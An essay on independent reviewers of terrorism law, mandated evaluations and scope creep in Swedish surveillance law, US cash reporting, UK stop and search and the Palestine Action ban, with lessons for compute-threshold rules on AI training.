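# Independent Reviewers and Mandated Evaluation as Checks on Expanding Regulation, with Lessons for Rules on Computing Power

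## What the checks are and how rules expand

In independent review of legislation, someone appointed from outside the ordinary chain of command monitors how a government uses a power and reports on it. Legislatures turn to it mostly when they pass broad laws in a hurry, or laws whose use the public cannot see, such as those on terrorism and surveillance. Under mandated evaluation, the law itself requires the government to examine the law's effects by a set date. Both address the worry that a power granted against a narrow danger will later be applied to people and conduct nobody had in mind when the law passed. That worry now extends to rules on the computing power behind artificial intelligence, which changes faster than most statutes do.

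Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces this pattern in Swedish surveillance law. In the early 1970s, a Terrorist Act let the authorities tap the phones of foreigners who faced deportation as suspected members of terrorist organisations but could not lawfully be sent home. The power was usually used on no more than three people a year. Two official inquiries in the late 1980s refused to support wider measures of this kind, and one called further exceptions "out of the question". In 2007 the legislature still gave the Security Service a wider mandate, covering terrorism and certain other crimes against national security, and the government cited the old Act as a precedent. A 2012 law then let law enforcement agencies approve their own requests for stored phone records, including past locations, if the records would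 be useful, without requiring suspicion.

### Scope creep and its three routes

Scope creep, also called mission creep, is the growth of a rule or power beyond the people, activities or purposes for which lawmakers justified it. It happens in three ways. The first is amendment, which widens the text of the rule. In 2015, for example, Sweden loosened the test that the Security Service must meet before it puts someone under preventive surveillance. The second is drift, in which the text stays the same but changing circumstances widen its effect. A duty to report large cash payments, for instance, comes to cover modest ones as inflation reduces the real value of the reporting threshold. The third is repurposing, which puts a power or a store of data to a new use. Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained access to fibre-optic cables in 2008 for defence purposes, and from 2013 the police could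 direct some of the collection towards their own concerns. That change also needed new rules, so the three categories can overlap.

Drift is the hardest to see, because nobody has to do anything. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define it as a shift in a policy's outcomes that results from failing to update its rules as circumstances change. Those who gain from the shift need only block the update. Drift can also shrink a policy. Of their four main American cases, welfare and disability insurance expanded while labour law and health care contracted. They call repurposing "conversion" and placing a new policy on top of an old one "layering". The Swedish Act of 2007 fits the definition of layering, but layering belongs with amendment because it requires lawmakers to adopt new text.

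Under the American cash-reporting rule, financial institutions must file a report whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, a threshold the Treasury set in 1972. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in December 2024 that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had been adjusted for inflation. The number of reports has grown by about 62 percent since fiscal year 2002. The GAO thought inflation may have contributed to this growth, and it found that law enforcement used only a small portion of the reports.

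Naarttijärvi describes a further kind of change, the safeguard rollback, in which the purpose of a power stays much the same while the conditions on its use weaken. Under the 2007 Act, the Security Service needed "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit one of a list of serious crimes. An evaluation found this standard hard to meet, partly because evidence strong enough to meet it would lead the authorities to open a formal criminal investigation instead. In 2015 the test became one of "significant risk", with an even lower bar for people who belonged to or supported a dangerous organisation. Such rollbacks are a form of amendment, since a lower bar brings more people within reach. They also attract less attention than a new power does because they are technical. In this case, the argument for loosening the law came from an evaluation.

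### Creep and open decision

Laws grow all the time, often for good reasons and after proper debate. The most useful guide to telling function creep from this kind of growth is Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg University. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that none had analysed it. Koops defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The system ends up doing something different in kind, but the change is imperceptible because each step looks like a little more of the same. Innovation may alter a system just as deeply. Koops distinguishes creep by people's failure to sufficiently acknowledge the transformation, which means they never have the discussion it calls for.

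An essay from the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, objects that this treats creep as an exception. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so anyone who builds one should expect it to be repurposed. That is a fair point about databases, but Koops's criterion still applies, because lawmakers can either debate a predictable expansion as a change in kind or let it pass as routine.

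Applying the criterion takes judgement, since a formal procedure does not guarantee that anyone debates the real change. Swedish legislators reused, almost verbatim, an old assessment that phone metadata was much less sensitive than the content of calls. That metadata was a list of numbers dialled from a landline in the 1960s, but by the time of the later reforms it could show where a person was from minute to minute. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended export licensing to data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and called this "a logical extension of existing controls". The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) points out that the agency had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity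 through the cloud fell outside those controls. The agency published the change and invited comments, but the rule took effect first.

### The four checks

A standing reviewer is a person or office with a continuing statutory duty to report on how a law is working. The best-known example is Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister who does the job part-time. An oversight board gives similar work to several members; the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats. An inspector general is an official inside a US department who audits and investigates it. A statutory review clause obliges government to evaluate a law by a set date, but need not create an office to do so. Examples include Britain's post-implementation reviews of regulations, normally due within five years, and the GAO's study of cash reports, which the Anti-Money Laundering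 Act of 2020 required, according to CUInsight's *CUNA meets with GAO on importance of updated CTR threshold*.

| Check | Who appoints | What they may see | To whom they report | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing reviewer | Ministers, or the head of state on their advice | Secret material: in Britain through security clearance and official cooperation, in Australia also through legal powers to compel evidence | The responsible minister, who puts the report before parliament | No, though governments often publish a response |
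| Oversight board | In the US, the President with the Senate's consent | Agency records, including classified ones | The President and Congress, and the public where secrecy allows | No |
| Inspector general | The President with the Senate's consent in large departments; often the agency's head in smaller bodies | The department's own records, with narrow exceptions | The head of the department and Congress | No, though managers have to answer recommendations |
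| Statutory review clause | Usually nobody; the law gives the task to a minister, department, commission or auditor | Whatever the evaluators can collect, often the department's own figures | The legislature, the public or both | Normally no; the duty ends with the report |

None of these people can repeal a law or halt an operation. They influence decisions through others, such as a minister who accepts a recommendation, a legislator who quotes a report in debate, or a judge who relies on its facts. Scholars disagree about whether review restrains a power or legitimates it, making it more acceptable without narrowing it.

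Courts are different because their rulings are binding. In the Tele2 case, the EU's Court of Justice required a court or an independent authority to approve access to communications data, and in 2019 Sweden moved that decision from the police to prosecutors. Naarttijärvi regards European judges as the main limit on Swedish governments in this field, but adds that they focus on safeguards and tend not to rule out surveillance itself. Courts must also wait for someone to bring a case, which is difficult for people who do not know they are under surveillance.

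An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a power on a fixed day unless the legislature votes to renew it. Under a review clause, by contrast, the power continues if politicians do nothing after an unwelcome evaluation. Legislatures sometimes combine the two so that a report arrives before the renewal vote.

### What a compute rule requires

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Regulators count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total work in a training run, from FLOPS, the number of operations per second. A cluster of chips running steadily at 10^20 FLOPS would perform 10^25 operations in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, and 10^26 in under twelve days. A compute threshold attaches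 legal duties to a total number of operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that the EU presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings additional obligations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The developer typically has to estimate its total, notify the authorities if it exceeds the threshold, and then assess and reduce the model's dangers. Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer can estimate compute before the model exists, and because only a few companies, the frontier developers, train at such a scale.

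Developers often rent their machines from cloud providers. Customer identification rules require these providers to establish who rents their computing power and sometimes for what, much as banks must know their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a detailed American draft of such a rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy, still listed it as a proposal in a copy from March 2025, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The draft would require US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records and make sure that foreign resellers ran the same checks. Providers would also have to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their service to train a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. A presidential order of January 2021 called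 for the identity checks as a way to catch foreign hackers, and a second order, in October 2023, called for the reports on AI training.

A compute threshold can drift as the $10,000 figure did, and can come to cover too much and too little at the same time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold in about twenty months. On that trend, a threshold set at the largest current model will in less than two years catch models trained with a tenth of the compute of the new leaders, perhaps from developers whom nobody meant to regulate. Some dangerous models may also fall below the threshold, because better algorithms extract more capability from each operation. Developers also rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and on compute spent while the model is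 running, so pre-training compute alone has become a weaker guide, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that such thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as an inexpensive first filter. A reviewer would have to check both for models the threshold catches unnecessarily and for dangerous models it misses.

### Five questions for every case

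Terrorism laws, business regulations and data-retention rules have little in common, so a comparison of the checks on them needs fixed questions:

1. What was the original purpose?
2. What expanded, and by which route?
3. What did the reviewer find?
4. What changed afterwards?
5. Would it have changed anyway?

The best evidence of a law's purpose is what ministers and drafters said before it passed, when they had no later use to defend. Naarttijärvi relied on this kind of evidence, using preparatory papers published between 1945 and 2013. Some purposes are so vague that no use could exceed them, and in those cases it may be impossible to answer the second question. The fourth question has to allow for both tightening and loosening, because a Swedish evaluation ended in a looser test.

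Cash reporting is a simple example of how the questions work. The rule was meant to give law enforcement highly useful information. Its reach grew by drift, and the GAO found that most of the reports went unused and recommended steps that included raising the threshold. In May 2026, nearly a year and a half after that recommendation, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, still gave the threshold as $10,000 in written testimony to Congress. The threshold had not changed, so there was no increase to credit to the GAO.

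The fifth question is the hardest, because a reform that follows a report may not have been caused by it. A government's statement that it acted on a recommendation is some evidence, but ministers also like to credit an independent figure for what they had already decided to do. It also helps to check the timing and look for other causes, such as a court judgment, a leak, an election or pressure from industry. In Sweden, for example, approval of requests for phone records passed from the police to prosecutors because of the Tele2 judgment, but anyone who looked only at the situation before and after might credit the country's tradition of official inquiries.

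## The UK Independent Reviewer and stop and search without suspicion

### The office and its origins

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation dates from the emergency laws against the Irish Republican Army (IRA) that Parliament passed in the 1970s and had to renew every year. David Anderson, who held the post in 2014, wrote in his working paper *Searchlight or Veil* (2014) that the need for renewal prompted ministers to seek an outside view. In March 1977 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, said he wanted to reassure people who did not support the IRA but worried about civil liberties. He chose Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister, to review the laws. Shackleton's terms of reference, printed in Hansard (1977), began "Accepting the continuing need for legislation against terrorism", so he could examine how the laws worked but not whether Britain should have them.

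Earl Jellicoe, who carried out a later review, complained in 1983 that the renewal debates got too little parliamentary time. The government responded by arranging an annual report to inform them. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's own history recounts how Lord Elton, a Home Office minister, explained the job to the House of Lords in March 1984. The reviewer would look at how the authorities used their powers and consider whether Parliament needed to know of any change in the pattern, which is close to a brief to watch for scope creep. The reviewer would also see secret papers, and so had to be someone whose reputation would support conclusions he could not fully explain in public. Sir Cyril Philips, Viscount Colville and John Rowe QC did the work until 2001. *The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (University of Birmingham, 2018) notes that they did it by convention,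 since no statute provided for it.

The Terrorism Act 2000 then made most of the powers permanent. The reviews continued, although the annual vote they had informed largely disappeared. They are now governed by section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which requires the Home Secretary to appoint a reviewer and lay each of the reviewer's reports before Parliament. The reviewer must report on the 2000 Act at least once a year. The section doesn't give the reviewer a right to see documents or require ministers to reply. Jonathan Hall, the reviewer from 2019 to 2026, said in Counsel's *To review or monitor terror laws* that the statute book contains very little about the role.

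The rest of the role, including access to secret material, is based on custom. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's website, the post is paid at a daily rate and comes with a room in the Home Office for reading classified papers. Anderson and Hall both kept up private practice as barristers and worked mainly from their London chambers. The reviewer cannot investigate individual complaints or offer redress. The government's formal replies can be slow. When Anderson (2011) published his first annual report, *Report on the Operation in 2010 of the Terrorism Act 2000*, the government had still not replied to his predecessor's report, which Parliament had received a year earlier.

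Five people have held the post since 2001:

- Lord Carlile of Berriew QC, September 2001 to February 2011
- David Anderson QC, February 2011 to February 2017
- Max Hill QC, March 2017 to October 2018
- Jonathan Hall KC, May 2019 to November 2026
- Rupert Jones, from 23 November 2026

Jones is a former judge who also sat on the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026). The post was vacant for more than six months after Hill left to become Director of Public Prosecutions.

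Publishing reports is nearly all a reviewer can do, so delay is damaging. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) explained that he normally gave the Home Secretary a draft in November for security and fact checks, and expected publication early the next year. He regretted that his report on 2022 had come out only in November 2024 and his report on 2023 only in July 2025. His report on 2024 appeared in April 2026, sixteen months after the end of that year.

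The wording of the duty makes such delays possible. As enacted, section 36 required the Home Secretary to lay a report before Parliament "on receiving" it. Since 2012 the Home Secretary has had to do so "as soon as" satisfied that publication will not prejudice criminal proceedings. The section gives no other ground for delay, but it also sets no deadline, and a minister who delays for another reason faces no obvious penalty.

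### How section 44 worked

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which let the police search people in the street without suspecting them of anything, was the hardest test of the office in its first decade under the new Act. After a bombing campaign in and around London between 1992 and 1994, Parliament had let the police stop vehicles at random where this would help prevent terrorism, and in 1996 it had extended the power to pedestrians. That year Lord Lloyd, a senior judge whom the government had asked to examine whether permanent terrorism laws were needed, looked at how the police used these powers in London. Between February and August they had searched about 9,700 drivers and passengers and 270 pedestrians. Lloyd thought they had shown "great discretion" and recommended keeping the power.

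The version in the 2000 Act had three stages, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010) sets out in detail:

1. **Authorisation.** A senior officer, at least an assistant chief constable or in London a commander, designated an area if he considered it "expedient for the prevention of acts of terrorism". The area could be as large as the whole police force district, and the authorisation could last up to 28 days. The police did not publish it.
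2. **Confirmation.** The authorisation lapsed after 48 hours unless the Home Secretary confirmed it. She could shorten or cancel it but could not redraw the area.
3. **Search.** Any constable in uniform could then stop a vehicle or pedestrian in the area and search for articles "of a kind which could be used in connection with terrorism". The constable needed no grounds for thinking that the person had any. Anyone who refused to stop committed an offence.

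An authorisation could last no more than 28 days, but officers could renew it as often as they liked if the Home Secretary confirmed each renewal. The Metropolitan Police renewed theirs every 28 days from 19 February 2001, the day the power came into force. The power therefore applied continuously across their whole district, which covers nearly all of Greater London and had more than seven million people.

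This was expansion by drift, since the text of the Act did not change, but it was unusual because an officer and a minister had to sign every renewal. In 2006 Lord Bingham, then the senior judge in the House of Lords, accepted that Parliament might not have foreseen a continuous succession of authorisations, but held that they were lawful because each one kept within the limits on time and area. The police also repurposed the power. Carlile found in 2009 that they sometimes used section 44 to help with ordinary policing, which he called "unacceptable".

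### Carlile's warnings and the number of stops

In his report on 2001, Carlile said that he had examined the full list of authorisations and that the power "works well", but that giving the reasons for them would not be in the public interest. The continuous coverage of London became public through a court case brought by two people whom police had searched near an arms fair. In his report on 2002 and 2003, Carlile described the rolling authorisations himself and acknowledged many complaints, several connected with protests against the Iraq war. He called London "a special case" and asked for clearer guidance for officers.

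He became more critical in 2005, when he suggested that the police could cut their use of the power by at least half without significant risk to the public. In May 2006 he noted that no Scottish force had ever authorised it, even for the 2005 G8 summit, and asked why England and Wales needed it. He found "little or no evidence" that it could prevent an attack better than ordinary search powers. He repeated this criticism every year, and each time he also concluded that section 44 remained "necessary and proportional".

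The table shows his advice alongside the official figures for England and Wales. The last column gives terrorism arrests per 10,000 stops.

| Year (April to March) | Carlile's latest advice | Stops | Terrorism arrests | Arrests per 10,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004/05 | Necessary, but officers need clearer guidance | 33,177 | 62 | 18.7 |
| 2005/06 | Use could fall by at least half | 44,543 | 105 | 23.6 |
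| 2006/07 | Police could use it less, and he expects them to | 37,197 | 14 (vehicle searches only) | about 6 (vehicle searches only) |
| 2007/08 | The Home Office should refuse more requests | 117,278 | 34 (vehicle searches only) | about 5 (vehicle searches only) |
| 2008/09 | He is "sure beyond any doubt" that police could use it less | 210,013 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 2009/10 | The Metropolitan Police should stop covering all of London | 91,568 | 2 | 0.2 |

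The stops and arrests for 2008/09 come from Home Office figures summarised by Statewatch, a civil liberties group. The figure of two arrests for 2009/10 comes from Anderson's report, which misprints the resulting rate as 0.02 percent instead of 0.002 percent. In 2008/09 the police made one terrorism arrest for about every 23,000 people they stopped. The total number of stops that year was about 255,700 when railway police and Scotland are included. The arrest rate fell so steeply after 2005/06 that a change in how forces recorded arrests may explain part of the drop, but the number of stops also grew much faster than the number of suspects could have.

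Convictions are a stricter measure, and Anderson found that none of the more than 600,000 stops in Great Britain led to a conviction for a terrorist offence, although a handful led to charges. Other methods did catch terrorists in those years. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2010) records 237 people convicted of terrorism-related offences after arrests between September 2001 and March 2010.

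Defenders of the power could argue that arrests are the wrong test because a deterred terrorist is never arrested. Lord Brown, another of the House of Lords judges, hoped that the risk of a random search would discourage terrorists from carrying their equipment. This argument is hard to disprove, but it does not explain why London needed the power everywhere and at all times while Scotland managed without it. Anderson added that visible patrols can also deter people. About 0.5 percent of section 44 stops in 2009/10 led to arrests for other crimes, compared with 8 percent for searches that required reasonable suspicion.

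The stops also did harm. Between 2006/07 and 2007/08, searches of black people rose by 322 percent and of Asian people by 277 percent, compared with 185 percent for white people. Young Muslim men told researchers from the Equality and Human Rights Commission that being stopped and searched had become their most regular contact with the police. Carlile reported evidence that officers trying to balance the statistics were stopping white people they had no reason to search. He thought this wasted resources and invaded those people's liberty.

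Carlile's advice did not slow the growth in stops. They more than tripled in the year after he asked the Home Office to refuse more requests, and nearly doubled again the following year. The immediate cause was a failed car bombing outside the Tiger Tiger nightclub in London's Haymarket in June 2007, which influenced anti-terrorism chiefs more than four years of reports had. They then ordered heavier use of section 44, according to The Independent's *Fall in number of people stopped and searched*.

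### Gillan and Quinton

A case brought by Kevin Gillan and Pennie Quinton exposed the rolling authorisations. On 9 September 2003, two officers stopped Gillan as he cycled to a demonstration against the arms fair in London's Docklands. They searched his rucksack and kept him for about twenty minutes. Quinton, a journalist, had come to film the protest. An officer searched her and told her to stop filming, although she had shown her press cards. The police found nothing incriminating on either of them.

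The claimants lost in every British court. In the House of Lords in March 2006, Lord Bingham listed eleven constraints on section 44. The tenth was the annual report, which he said Carlile had written with "commendable thoroughness, fairness and expertise". He also relied on Carlile's view that the power was necessary and that London was a special case. Having a reviewer therefore helped the government to defend the power, although Carlile was criticising it and had by then suggested halving its use. Lord Brown mentioned that suggestion in the same judgment, but it did not affect the result.

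The government made the same argument in Strasbourg, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected it on 12 January 2010. The judges observed that Carlile could only report on how the law worked in general. He could not cancel or alter an authorisation, even though he had said in every report since May 2006 that the police could use section 44 less. The judges also used two of his findings as evidence against the government. He had written that none of the many thousands of searches had related to a terrorism offence, and that the police had stopped people who obviously did not fit any known profile of a terrorist. The court cited both findings, together with the official count of stops, to show how widely officers were using their discretion.

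The court's reasoning followed the three stages of the power. An officer could authorise searches because they were "expedient", meaning merely helpful, so nobody had to ask whether they were necessary or proportionate. The limits on time and area had failed in London, where the police simply renewed the authorisation. No Home Secretary appeared ever to have refused or shortened one, although Carlile's request that officials refuse "more often" implies that they had refused some. Finally, a constable could act on a hunch, which made misuse almost impossible to prove. The court unanimously held that the searches had violated the right to respect for private life, because the law gave too little protection against arbitrary use.

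### Suspension and the tighter test

The police went on using section 44 while the government sought a further hearing. The court refused that request in late June 2010, which made the judgment final. By then a general election had replaced the Labour government with a coalition. In July the new Home Secretary, Theresa May, suspended the power in practice by issuing interim guidance that confined it to vehicles and required reasonable suspicion. In March 2011 she replaced section 44 with section 47A through a remedial order, which lets ministers amend an Act quickly to cure a breach of human rights. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 later made section 47A permanent.

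Under section 47A, a senior officer must reasonably suspect "that an act of terrorism will take place" and must consider the authorisation necessary to prevent it. The area and duration must be no greater than necessary, and the maximum is 14 days instead of 28. A code of practice requires a detailed account of the intelligence behind each authorisation and a fresh assessment for each renewal. The code does not allow a general high level of threat to be the sole basis for an authorisation. It also rules out searches meant to reassure the public, deter terrorists or gather intelligence, which had been among the main arguments for blanket coverage.

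A constable still needs no suspicion to stop and search someone once an authorisation is in force. Anderson saw little value and some risk in random stops, and recommended that officers choose people using intelligence or risk factors as far as possible. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a judge to approve authorisations in advance.

The new test sharply reduced use of the power. By July 2011 no force in the United Kingdom had authorised a search under section 47A, and Anderson noted that the grounds did not exist in London even on the day of the royal wedding that April. Police in Great Britain first used the power in September 2017, briefly, after the bombing of an Underground train at Parsons Green. That fits the purpose Carlile had described for section 44, a response to heightened danger at particular places and times.

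### What ended the practice

The number of stops had already fallen before the Strasbourg court ruled, though the law changed only afterwards. At the peak in 2008/09, police in Great Britain made about 21,300 stops a month. In the last three months of 2009, according to the Home Office, they made 22,092, or about 7,400 a month. Roughly two-thirds of the decline therefore came before both the ruling and the election.

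Most of that early fall came from a decision by the Metropolitan Police. In May 2009 the force published the first findings of its own review, which favoured keeping the power near important sites and using searches based on suspicion elsewhere. From September it stopped covering all of London and limited its authorisations to about 10 percent of its area. Carlile had asked for this kind of change, and in June 2009 he wrote that he was frustrated it had not yet happened. He has a better claim to credit for this step than for any other. But he had been asking for cuts since 2005, and the force acted only when it faced other pressures at the same time. In March 2009 the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the use of terrorism powers against peaceful protesters, and in May, the same month the police published their findings, the Strasbourg court heard Gillan and Quinton's case. The police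 may have acted partly to improve their position before the court's ruling, which went against them.

The judgment of January 2010 did not stop the searches by itself, and officers carried out about 4,000 a month in the first half of that year. Searches fell sharply after Theresa May's announcement in July, and in the last three months of 2010 the police made 30 stops in the whole of Great Britain. The change of government clearly affected the timing, since the coalition had promised to correct the law "in favour of liberty" while Labour had contested the ruling. A re-elected Labour government would still have faced a final judgment that the powers were unlawful, and would probably have had to narrow them within a year or two.

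The reviewer contributed to the repeal mostly indirectly, by providing evidence. Carlile wrote in June 2009 that he was "not in favour of repealing section 44", so its abolition went further than he had recommended. But he had seen the authorisations and the secret reasoning behind them, so the government could not easily dispute his statement that the searches had produced no terrorism convictions. That evidence led to a change in the law only after a court with the power to bind the government intervened, nearly five years after he first called for the police to halve their use of the power.

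## The UK terrorism definition, property damage and Palestine Action

The reform of stop and search did not change the Terrorism Act's definition of terrorism, on which most of the Act's other powers depend. In July 2025 the government relied on that definition to ban Palestine Action, a protest group known for damaging the property of defence firms. In his April 2026 report, Jonathan Hall, then the Independent Reviewer, examined the part of the definition that made the ban possible. He also warned that ministers were copying terrorism offences into immigration law. Yet in the same years he called for new powers, and ministers acted on several of his requests.

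### Proscription and the property limb

The Home Secretary may proscribe, or ban, an organisation if she believes that it is "concerned in terrorism". *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) explains that this covers groups that commit terrorist acts, prepare for them, or promote or encourage them. Parliament must approve each ban, after which it is a crime to belong to the group, invite support for it, or display anything that arouses reasonable suspicion of being a member or supporter.

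Under the 2000 Act, terrorism normally means an act or threat meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause and to influence a government or intimidate the public. It must also involve one of several listed harms, such as serious violence against a person or "serious damage to property". Because property damage can meet this requirement, the Home Secretary can ban a group that has never tried to hurt anyone.

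Earlier terrorism laws referred to violence for political ends and did not distinguish violence against people from violence against property. In his 1996 review, Lord Lloyd worried about serious damage by animal rights extremists, among other things. The government's 1998 consultation paper kept "serious violence" central to the definition of terrorism but proposed that the law also cover new dangers such as hacking and the contamination of water supplies. The Act that followed included serious property damage without requiring violence, and it did not say how much damage was serious. Lord Carlile defended the inclusion of property damage in 2007, citing a threat to bomb schools at the weekend, when they are empty, and an attack on gas or electricity mains. Lawmakers therefore had some activists in mind, but the examples they and Carlile gave were mostly of damage that would frighten the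 public or cut off essential services.

### The ban and the arrests

Palestine Action carried out a series of break-ins and other protests, mostly against defence firms. The government moved to ban the group after members broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and damaged two planes. According to *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (Tobin, 2026), the Home Office relied particularly on a 2024 raid aimed at Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, to justify the ban. The House of Commons approved the ban by 385 votes to 26.

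Police made 3,034 terrorism arrests in 2025, up from 248 in 2024, according to Home Office figures reported by UnHerd (2026). Of these, 2,779 were related to Palestine Action, and the other 255 were close to the 2024 total. The National (2026) found that, by March 2026, expressions of support for the group had led to 43 percent of all terrorism arrests in Britain since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tobin put the number of arrests at more than 4,000 by early November.

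The arrest total partly measures how many people were willing to be arrested. A campaign called Defend Our Juries set out to provoke mass arrests by organising demonstrations at which people held up placards supporting Palestine Action. But the total also shows how far a ban extends the reach of terrorism law. In all of 2024, prosecutors brought only 17 cases in which a proscription offence was the main charge, and two of those were for displaying articles such as flags.

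The courts have disagreed about the ban. Three High Court judges ruled in February 2026 that it was unlawful, but it stayed in force while the government appealed. In June five Court of Appeal judges reversed that ruling and called the ban a "justified and proportionate" interference with freedom of expression. The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026) reported that prosecutions could then resume. Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the group, took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it on 4 and 5 November and reserved its judgment. At the start of December the court had not yet ruled and the ban still stood.

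The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) sets out the main arguments. Ammori's barrister said that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The Home Office answered that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody uses violence or intends to endanger life. That is a fair reading of the Act, which also sets no minimum share of a group's actions that must be terrorism. If the ban is scope creep, it came about through repurposing, because ministers applied the property limb to a protest movement without Parliament having changed it. Parliament voted on the ban, but MPs could not amend the definition in that vote.

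### Hall's analysis of serious damage

Hall wrote most of his analysis before the High Court ruled, and he left the merits of the ban for his next report. He concentrated on the part of the definition that covers property damage and found that no court had decided what it means. In ordinary criminal law, "damage" is a very wide term that courts have applied to flooding a police cell and putting water-soluble paint on a pavement. If the word has the same meaning in the Terrorism Act, only the word "serious" keeps a group such as Just Stop Oil, whose climate activists have used paint and slogans, from being treated as terrorists.

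The meaning of "serious" is also uncertain. A court could count only the cost of repairs, or include the profits a business lost while it was closed. It could combine the damage from several small attacks, such as attacks on different branches of a bank. Or it might ask whether the damage put lives at risk or affected national security, as damage to fighter jets might.

Hall thought it "unthinkable" to remove property damage from the definition altogether. A bombing campaign against empty buildings would still frighten people, and an attack on property may endanger the guards, police officers or owners who try to stop it. He suggested several ways in which Parliament could narrow the limb if it wished:

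- require a risk to human life or limb, as Canada and New Zealand do
- set a minimum value for the damage, or require damage that would normally earn a long sentence, for example three years in prison
- require a violent method, such as an explosion
- require a connection with national security
- exclude protest that does not put people at risk, as Australia does

Some of these changes might not have prevented the ban on Palestine Action. Military aircraft are obviously connected to national security. Hall also tentatively distinguished damage that draws attention to a cause, such as painting a bridge, from "direct action" meant to disrupt a target, and much of what the group did was direct action. Requiring violence or a risk to life would have made the government's case harder, though the outcome would depend on disputed facts about particular raids.

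Hall considered how the offence of displaying support would apply to a placard that opposed the ban without supporting the group. The offence requires no intent, and the police need only reasonable suspicion, so an officer might argue that anyone who objects to a ban is probably a supporter. Hall found this "troubling", because people must be free to disagree publicly with the Home Secretary. He proposed interpreting the offence by concentrating on the person holding the placard rather than on how the words might look to others. Where many people object to a ban, an objection alone does not necessarily suggest support for the group. He admitted that this interpretation might descend into "semantics".

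Tabahriti's *UK watchdog says counterterrorism law could hit protests, free speech* presented the report as a warning that ministers risked stretching terrorism law beyond its original purpose. Hall's text is more guarded. None of his nine formal recommendations concerned the property limb, so the government could respond to all of them without saying whether it would narrow the definition. The report came out nine months after the ban, too late to influence the decision.

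### Terrorism offences in immigration law

Hall was more direct about the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill, which was before Parliament when he wrote. The bill adapted measures from terrorism law for use against people-smuggling gangs. One of its models was the offence of possessing material likely to be useful to a terrorist, a precursor offence that allows the police to step in before anyone has attempted an attack. Hall wrote that such offences define the scope of criminal liability differently from ordinary crimes, and that Parliament had accepted them because of an exceptional danger.

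He described these offences as "escaping the ranch", a phrase he borrowed from his adviser Clive Walker, a law professor. He feared that measures passed for serious threats to national security would become normal tools against general crime and then be impossible to remove. He also pointed out that immigration law has no equivalent of the Independent Reviewer, which means the offences lose the reviewer's scrutiny when they move there.

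Hall identified the repurposing while lawmakers could still see it happening, which is rare for a reviewer. Carlile described the misuse of section 44 only after police had used it to search people for years. But Hall's warning had a weakness, which he acknowledged in a footnote: "I have not been immune to this." In March 2025, after the murder of three children at a dance class in Southport, he had proposed an offence modelled on terrorism law for people who prepare mass killings without an ideological motive. The government accepted the proposal.

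### Requests for more power

The Southport proposal was one of several. In November 2024 Hall said that Britain needed a new offence to deal with people who travel abroad to join terrorist organisations (Jacques, 2024, *Terrorism legislation ‘inadequate’ for those travelling abroad, says Independent Reviewer*). Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, did not commit to creating one. The Independent quoted her as saying that officials would keep assessing how far the gap in the law prevented prosecutions, and what exemptions for humanitarian work a new offence might need.

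The government was quicker to adopt his proposals on state threats, meaning spying, sabotage and intimidation by foreign governments. Ministers had used proscription against private organisations but not against parts of a foreign state, such as Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. In December 2024 they asked Hall whether terrorism law contained tools they could copy or adapt. Hall's *Legislation to Address State-Based Security Threats to the United Kingdom* (19 May 2025) recommended a power to issue notices against foreign intelligence services as "an equivalent to proscription". That day the government promised the Commons a new proscription power, with offences for inviting support for a listed body, according to Westminster Brief's *National Security Act 2023 charges*. A year later Hall said he was pleased that ministers were doing what he had recommended, according to The Daily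 Brit's *Government’s terrorism adviser said he recommended powers to ban the IRGC*.

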